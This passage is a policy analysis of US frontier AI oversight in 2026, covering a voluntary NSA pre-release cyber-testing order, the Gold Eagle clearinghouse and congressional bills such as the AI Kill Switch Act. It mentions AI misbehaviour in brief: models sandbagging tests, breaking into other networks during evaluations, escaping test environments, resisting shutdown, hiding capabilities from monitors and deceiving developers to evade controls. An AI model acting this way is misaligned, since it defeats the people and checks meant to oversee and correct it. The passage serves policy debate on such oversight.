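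ANCHOR-CI is legally in operation, initially for two years, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*. How active it is remains less clear. Its bylaws and membership were unsettled when DHS announced it, and there is little public information about which councils have met since. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) urged CISA to publish clear membership rules and explain its decisions, because DHS first had to rebuild trust with companies.

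If AI developers do join, their warnings may not reach the officials who deal most directly with frontier models, because the White House left CISA out of its 2026 AI task force. Developers can also decline, and ANCHOR-CI gives CISA no power to question those that do.

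## Government access to models before release

None of the routes so far would let the government test an unwilling developer's general-purpose model before its public release. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for early access to some models but gives officials no legal power to require it. Several leading developers have shown officials their models early, and at least one has delayed a release at the government's request. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which gave other developers a strong reason to cooperate.

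### What the order says

Work on the order began after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. Executive Order 14409, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

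1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
2. The director of the NSA decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing passes the threshold.
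4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury and CISA help design the process, but the NSA makes the central decision. The 30 days of access come before the release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government a single day would be within the order's terms.

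Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the order sets no deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered or to give advice on trusted partners. Officials could therefore delay a cooperative developer for more than 30 days. The order provides for the protection of developers' confidential information and intellectual property, but it expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that wanted enforceable protection would need a separate agreement.

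The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause conceded little power, because the President could not have imposed such a requirement without a statute, as the legal journal Just Security notes, and the order cites none. It also applies only to that section and does not affect officials' powers under other laws.

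### What changed from the May draft

Politico published a leaked draft of the order on May 22. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical. The main difference is the requested period of access before release, which was up to 90 days in the draft and is up to 30 days in the final order.

Trump had called off an earlier signing because he worried the draft would burden the industry. David Sacks, an adviser who favors light regulation, had lobbied against it. Sacks told journalists afterward that the shorter period was a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. That is plausible, since 90 days can exceed the gap between two versions of a model. The clause against licensing was already in the leaked draft, so it does not explain why Trump changed his mind.

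Sacks also said the order should apply only to models that are a big step forward in hacking ability, as Mythos was, and not to routine updates. The order's text contains no such limit, and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA's threshold works that way.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The order also required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and the clearinghouse is supposed to collect reports of these flaws, check them and help get the most dangerous ones repaired. The administration launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and prioritizing flaws.

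According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Defense Department, DHS and CISA. Officials planned to use Mythos to search for flaws, although the administration had forced Anthropic to take it offline a month earlier. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said developers of open-source AI models were taking part but did not name them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

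In August, CISA and the Treasury released software that removes duplicate vulnerability reports and helps confirm that the rest are real. According to Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that qualify then become cases in VINCE, an existing system that CISA uses to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE.

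Gold Eagle mainly coordinates work on software vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), and it cannot require anyone to fix them. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that the launch announcement did not specify what commitments, if any, software makers would make to write patches or infrastructure operators to install them.

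In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), security experts were divided about the value of Gold Eagle. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thought sorting reports and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the government did it well. But she said the Carnegie Mellon group had too few analysts and that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor saw no need for Gold Eagle, because private companies were already doing the work and Congress had given the government's part to CISA.

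Both also questioned the Treasury's role. It may have been chosen because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but software makers and independent researchers have worked with CISA and Carnegie Mellon for years and barely know the Treasury. That matters because reporting is voluntary. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* likewise concludes that success depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share what they find.

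A senior official said at the launch that Gold Eagle also depended on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. That law was due to expire on September 30, 2026, so a company considering Gold Eagle may want to check whether Congress has renewed it. The law firm Wiley advised in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that if the law lapsed, companies might need to look to the terms of their participation for protection.

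For a frontier AI developer, Gold Eagle is mostly a place to report flaws that the developer's models find in other companies' software. It does not examine the developer's own security, and reporting a flaw there does not count as reporting an incident.

### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

The government was testing models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has had voluntary access to unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Many of the other leading developers agreed to similar testing in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that by late June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review, and the White House was pressing Meta to do the same. The framework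 the June order called for was not ready until August, so these reviews probably took place under the Commerce agreements.

The order does not cancel those agreements, and a developer could give the same model to both CAISI and the NSA. They differ in several ways:

| | Commerce agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Main testing body | CAISI, a civilian center | NSA, an intelligence agency |
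| Dangers | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and others | Cyberattacks |
| Which models | Those the developer agrees to share | Those above a secret threshold that the developer agrees to share |
| Role of the Commerce Department | Runs the tests | Consulted on the design |

Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher who supported the order, would have preferred to build on CAISI. He thought a civilian standards body would be more open and less likely to expand its role unnoticed, and that foreign customers might distrust a model that had gone through a spy agency before release. The NSA could still contribute a secret test. Its knowledge of how real attackers work is a good reason to involve it, but a weaker reason to let it decide which models qualify.

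### What the government can do with a bad result

Suppose the NSA finds that a new model can break into bank networks without human help. Under the order, officials could warn the developer and ask it to add safeguards or delay the release. They could also give banks early access to find and fix their own weaknesses first, and could pass the flaws to Gold Eagle. A month's warning could be useful. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers began exploiting a flaw.

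If the developer refused to wait, the order would give officials no way to stop it, so they would need some other law. Two cases in June 2026, before the framework was final, suggest how that might work.

On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version of that model already released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, perhaps because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The administration relaxed the order a few weeks later.

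This is the closest the government has come to ordering a developer to withdraw a model, but officials did not base the decision on a test under the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that they apparently acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Transformer calls the decision arbitrary because officials made it without a formal testing process or agreed threshold, and criticizes them for using export law for a purpose it was not designed for. Export controls also restrict only transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so a developer that could verify its customers might be able to keep serving Americans.

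In the second case, OpenAI had planned to make its GPT-5.6 models generally available on June 26, but instead released them only to a small group of partners. It said publicly that the government had requested this. Federal officials had vetted the group, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The request therefore delayed general release by at least 12 days, although no one appears to have ordered OpenAI to comply.

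The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the two cases are connected because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the program is now voluntary "in name only". OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had worked with government testers for two years. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited launch "bad news", which suggests he would have chosen otherwise.

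The think tank also says the export controls contradict the order's promise not to create licensing. This is a fair political criticism, but the promise legally covers only what that section of the order authorizes, and the Commerce Department was using a different law.

### A framework that few people have read

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a way to test the hacking capabilities of advanced American models. The White House had not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and still had not by October 13.

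On that second date, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed several things outsiders could not determine, including which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it. He also asked whether a participating developer may still share its model with foreign governments. The answer could matter a great deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests many of the same models.

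Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on purpose, and some questions might teach attackers something. These reasons do not obviously apply to the scheme's rules. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that most employees at AI companies have no security clearance, so the researchers who train a model may not be able to learn whether the threshold covers it. Hammond noted that developers already publish results on dangerous capabilities without releasing the questions.

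Secrecy may also favor large companies. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. A small laboratory might not know what officials expected until it was ready to release a model, while OpenAI could plan for those expectations months ahead.

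### Models that could escape the order

The order fits some dangerous models much better than others because its threshold measures cyber capability and the government gets access before release. The table assumes the developer is willing to cooperate.

| Model | Would the order lead to government access? |
|---|---|
| A skilled hacker that the developer plans to sell | Yes |
| A model that can help make a pathogen but is poor at hacking | No |
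| A skilled hacker that only the developer's own staff use | Probably not, since the developer plans no release |
| A small update to a covered model | Unclear, because the threshold is secret |
| A skilled hacker whose weights anyone will be able to download | Yes, but nobody could recall the copies after release |

The second case may be uncommon among the most advanced general-purpose models, which tend to improve at many things together. A model that helps with biology is often good at programming too, so it may pass the cyber threshold. But a smaller model trained specifically on biological data might not pass it. Even when a model passes, the order directs the agencies to assess only its cyber capabilities. Officials could look for other dangers during the 30 days if the terms of access allowed it, or leave that work to CAISI.

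Models for internal use are a more serious omission. A developer can ask the NSA about a model under development, but the order doesn't encourage this if the developer has no plans to release the model. Such a model can still cause harm. In several of the 2026 incidents, models broke into other organizations during the developer's own tests, before any 30-day period would have begun. A thief could also copy such a model's weights, and the order sets no security standard for storing them.

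### The AI task force and CISA's absence

On October 4, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups.

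The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, or until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to evaluate three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
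- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses;
- control of models and accountability for them.

The last two go well beyond the June order, so the task force could recommend filling some of the order's gaps but could not fill them on its own.

CISA has had no visible part in this work. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted its absence the day after the announcement, and it was still missing from public discussion of the task force in early November. Experts told Geller that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security. A water utility or a hospital is much more likely to know someone at CISA than in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

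Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios in May that CISA would normally tell policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but that it no longer had the "bench strength" to do so. If he was right, a seat for CISA on the task force would be worth less than it once was, at least until the agency rebuilds its staff. CISA also keeps its roles in Gold Eagle and the June order's testing process. The greater danger is probably that the task force will write advice for infrastructure operators without hearing from the officials who know what a small utility can do.

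### The case for and against voluntary access

The best argument for the voluntary approach is speed. The agencies had a framework about two months after Trump signed the order, far less time than CISA has spent on CIRCIA's reporting rule. Officials can also change a voluntary test when models change, without a new round of public comment.

Trust is another argument for keeping access voluntary, as it is for keeping CISA an adviser. Before the order, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed that developers give CAISI any model with significantly new capabilities a few weeks before release. Their proposal would need no new law. The James Madison Institute supported it partly because it feared that later administrations would use any compulsory checkpoint as a political tool.

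The events of June weaken the argument about trust. Developers now have reason to think that officials may act against a model they dislike, whether or not its developer took part in testing. That may produce more cooperation in the short run, but fear of export controls also gives developers a reason to withhold information from officials. The administration put this pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI without the safeguards that a licensing law would normally include, such as published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal. An informal request is also harder to challenge than a formal permit requirement, because a company that agrees to it has no order to contest in court.

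The Center for American Progress worries about favoritism too. Officials help decide who gets a powerful model early, and they could in theory choose one political party's organization and leave out the other's. There is no public evidence that they have done this, but favoritism would be hard to detect while the framework and partner lists stay secret.

Other critics think the order asks for too little. No rule stops a developer from declining to take part, offering access for only a few days, or releasing a model that failed the test. Pressure may work on OpenAI or Google, which have federal contracts and many foreign customers. It would work less well on a developer that had neither, or under a president who did not want to apply it. The order covers only one of the four requirements, testing before release, and only for developers that agree to it.

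## What a binding statute would have to contain

An official who tried to make the June order's voluntary testing mandatory by stretching an existing infrastructure law would probably lose in court. The alternative is a new statute, and Congress had several bills before it by December 2026. Only one of the main federal proposals would put CISA in charge.

### How a court would treat an order from CISA

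Suppose a developer's unreleased model escapes from its test environment twice in a week. CISA orders the company to stop training the model for 30 days, citing the agency's duty to coordinate a national effort against risks to critical infrastructure. The developer asks a federal court to cancel the order.

Before *Loper Bright*, CISA could have argued that its duty to protect infrastructure might include a power to stop whatever threatens it, and relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A judge can now treat that reading only as one more argument. CISA would probably have lost even under *Chevron*, because its founding act describes voluntary help and disclaims any new regulatory authority.

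The developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The agency had based the plan on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programs. Similar circumstances would count against CISA. Its founding act does not mention AI models, and lawmakers spent much of 2026 debating bills that would create a power to stop such models, which suggests they did not think CISA already had that power.

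A judge would probably consider the full power CISA was claiming, which would extend to any developer for any length of time. That would weaken the argument that a 30-day order to one company is much smaller than a national energy policy. CISA could make a better argument from national security, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine in that field. But in February 2026 the Court held that a 1977 emergency powers law did not authorize President Trump's tariffs, although he had presented them as a response to foreign threats.

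Under either doctrine, Congress can give an agency wide discretion if it does so openly. In *Loper Bright* the Court accepted that a statute can let an agency define a term or can use flexible words such as "reasonable", with judges checking that the agency stays within its limits. TSA's emergency statute is direct enough to serve as a model.

### Two drafts of the power to stop a model

Two House bills from July 2026 contain most of the parts a workable power needs. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) led the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the text of the Kill Switch Act with the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

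| Choice | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive an order | A company that offers outsiders a model built with over $100 million of computing power and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Required finding | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
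| What officials can restrict | Mainly use of the model | Development, release and internal use |
| Duration | No stated limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| Review | The Secretary of Homeland Security, then the federal appeals court in Washington | A fast hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce must justify the order, then the federal courts in Washington |
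| Highest fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal penalties if willful |

**Coverage.** Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, but it is an imperfect measure of danger because a model trained with less can also be harmful. As computing gets cheaper, more companies could afford 10²⁶ calculations each year, so the FRONTIER Act would cover more of them unless officials raised the number, which the July version allowed. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold would have the opposite effect. The bill prices computing power at current cloud rates, so a training run of the same size might fall below the threshold a few years later. CISA could correct this in the annual update the bill requires.

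A revenue test exempts small companies, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory with no product. The Kill Switch Act also covers a model only if outsiders have access to it, so a developer could escape an order about its most capable model by keeping it for its own staff. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it uses revenue and spending only to decide who has the heavier duties, such as yearly audits, and allows emergency orders to any developer above the computing threshold.

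A threshold based on capability would match the danger most closely, but it requires testing the model, which is difficult if the developer refuses. A named list, like TSA's list of critical pipelines, makes clear who must comply, but it omits a new laboratory until officials notice it. Congress could combine these approaches by setting a default threshold based on computing power and letting the agency add a named company on evidence of what its models can do.

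The Kill Switch Act generally applies only after something has gone wrong. The incidents it covers include a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, concealing a capability from a monitor, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. It also covers unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act on a foreseeable risk, so it is the only one of the two they could use if tests of an unreleased model gave alarming results. Its harm threshold is higher, at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

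The Kill Switch Act also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws. This exclusion could cover the break-in at Hugging Face just before the bill's introduction. OpenAI described the break-in as part of "an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could argue that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that a model inside another company's network has left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". A safer statute would end the exclusion as soon as a test affects anyone outside the company running it.

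**Duration and review.** Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. It must obey the order in the meantime, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. This comes close to the test's order to stop, but an order with no end date could keep a business closed long after the developer fixed the problem. Expiration dates force officials to review their orders, but they also create work, because a model that can help make a pathogen will still be able to do so when the order expires.

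The July FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could then have trouble citing such a risk to justify export controls like those it imposed on Anthropic in June 2026.

**Penalties.** Unlike TSA's fines, the maximum fine under the Kill Switch Act would be hard for a leading developer to ignore. It would have equaled roughly half of Anthropic's daily revenue in February 2026. But it could be hard to collect, because the Secretary would impose it after a hearing inside the department. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants facing civil fines for securities fraud are entitled to a jury. A developer would probably make the same argument, so Congress should make sure the Attorney General can seek the fines in court. The bill already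 lets the Attorney General sue for other relief, and a company that defied a judge's order would risk contempt.

The Kill Switch Act would give CISA 90 days to write its first rules, although the agency has spent more than four years on the rules for CIRCIA. The bill puts its main definitions in the statute, which partly guards against delay because officials could order a shutdown before any rule existed. The duties to maintain a shutdown capability and report incidents would not take effect until CISA issued its rules. Incident reports would be due within 15 days, far longer than the test's 72 hours.

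The Commerce Department already has a testing center, CAISI, but it would also need many more people. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill's July version, lists the jobs one new office would have, including licensing private evaluators, reviewing every incident report, revising the thresholds and advising on emergency orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly concluded that most of what a system proposed by OpenAI needed did not exist yet.

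CISA knows more than Commerce about how shutting down an AI model could affect a hospital or utility that depends on it. A law that put Commerce in charge could therefore require it to consult CISA before taking a widely used model offline.

### Why Congress did not require more of infrastructure companies

Congress has considered mandatory security for critical infrastructure before. In 2012 the Senate voted 52 to 46 to end a filibuster of a bill that would have set cybersecurity standards, eight votes short of the 60 needed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill even after its sponsors made the standards voluntary. President Obama's 2013 order on infrastructure cybersecurity followed from that defeat.

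In March 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created in 2018 to develop a national cyber strategy, proposed a bargain for the companies whose failure would do the most damage. They would meet additional security requirements in return for special government help, including threat intelligence and some protection from lawsuits. Representative James Langevin, a member of the commission, got a version into the House's defense bill in 2022. Trade groups objected that it would duplicate rules their members already followed, and Congress left it out of the final act.

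President Biden went further in his National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, which called for minimum requirements across critical infrastructure. He planned to use existing powers where agencies had them, and an early result was the Environmental Protection Agency's failed memorandum on water systems. He also planned to ask Congress to fill the gaps, but the additional powers never became law.

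A law requiring companies to prevent cyberattacks faced several obstacles. Banks and electric utilities already had regulators and did not want CISA as another. Each sector answers to different committees in Congress, whose members had little reason to give up control of an industry. Republicans, who were generally more skeptical of new regulation, took over the House two months before Biden released his cybersecurity strategy. Congress did pass CIRCIA in March 2022, which suggests it found a duty to report attacks much easier to accept than a duty to prevent them.

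A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in June 2026 returns to the idea of covering every critical infrastructure sector. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the bill would give CISA nine months to update the cybersecurity plans for all 16 sectors and would require the agency to assess threats from AI. The updated plans alone would not bind AI developers.

Some of these obstacles are smaller for frontier AI. It has only a few leading developers, they have no existing federal regulator, and some of them want a law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says developers should secure their whole development environment against internal and external threats, and share the details with a designated agency on request. The commission's bargain might also suit them, since the government could offer to vet employees with access to model weights. Congress could do all this without designating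 AI as a critical infrastructure sector.

### What California and New York already require

States have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act differ mainly in their deadlines and penalties:

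| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

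California chose as recipient its Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency and its closest equivalent to CISA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency combined. New York chose a department that already enforces cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers.

SB 53 covers some things that CIRCIA leaves out. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But they must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a model, and the developer would not have to report it to California until someone used the copy to hurt people.

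California and New York both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives each state a weak security baseline. Neither law lets state officials test a model before release or order a developer to stop training.

The federal government has tried to displace such laws since 2025, when a budget bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order seeking a single national approach, and told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt, or override with federal law, state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. *Compromise Necessary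 but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that preemption will need votes from both parties.

The administration wants states to leave AI alone, which seems at odds with its wish for them to protect their own power plants and water systems. The Congressional Research Service reports that in March 2025 DHS directed the executive branch to hand most infrastructure risk management to the states.

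Preemption became a condition of a bipartisan bill. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support one, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. Their June discussion draft would have preempted state frontier laws for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The July FRONTIER Act targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws by name, though it let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules. Some conservatives objected to preemption, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

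By December the idea had lost support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that none of the three leading federal bills would preempt stronger state laws. Congress had passed none of them, so no federal AI statute displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### The federal proposals and who would run them

Those three bills are a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors had published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The table also includes the Kill Switch Act, a draft that Anthropic circulated in October, and S. 2938, an older U.S. Senate bill.

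| Proposal | Lead department | Testing before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, through CISA | None | After an incident |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Private evaluators | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Private evaluators, then government approval | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes |
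| Anthropic's draft | Commerce | Periodic review by private evaluators | Only for an imminent risk |
| S. 2938 | Energy | A federal evaluation program | No release without compliance |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to supplying testing and an order to stop, the two requirements that infrastructure law most lacks. Federal evaluators would test models before the developer released them or used them internally, and the Secretary of Commerce could block an unsafe release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Most of these measures would take 18 months to begin, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem, and 18 months is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few weeks.

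Anthropic's draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would have allowed developers to pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and would have preempted some state laws. Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company then said it would revise the draft.

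On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published five principles for legislation (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal is considerably tougher than the October draft, which dealt with blocking a model's release or use.

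*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply.

The October draft gives the objection some support, because Anthropic proposed a high bar for government action and evaluators paid by the developers. The November outline supports it less, because a wait before using a stronger model would slow Anthropic's own research. Congress could also protect small companies with thresholds like those in the July FRONTIER Act, which reserved continuous outside assessment for developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Capture remains a danger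 under any of these bills, since even government evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its views. Rotating evaluators and publishing their findings would be a better response to that danger than having no evaluators.

The White House has also made demands without a new law. Its AI task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, but no existing statute appears to penalize a developer that misses the deadline.

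Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That includes the Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Democrats, who will then control both chambers, may be more willing to regulate AI, but they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Only one Republican, Maloy, has formally backed any of the three leading bills.
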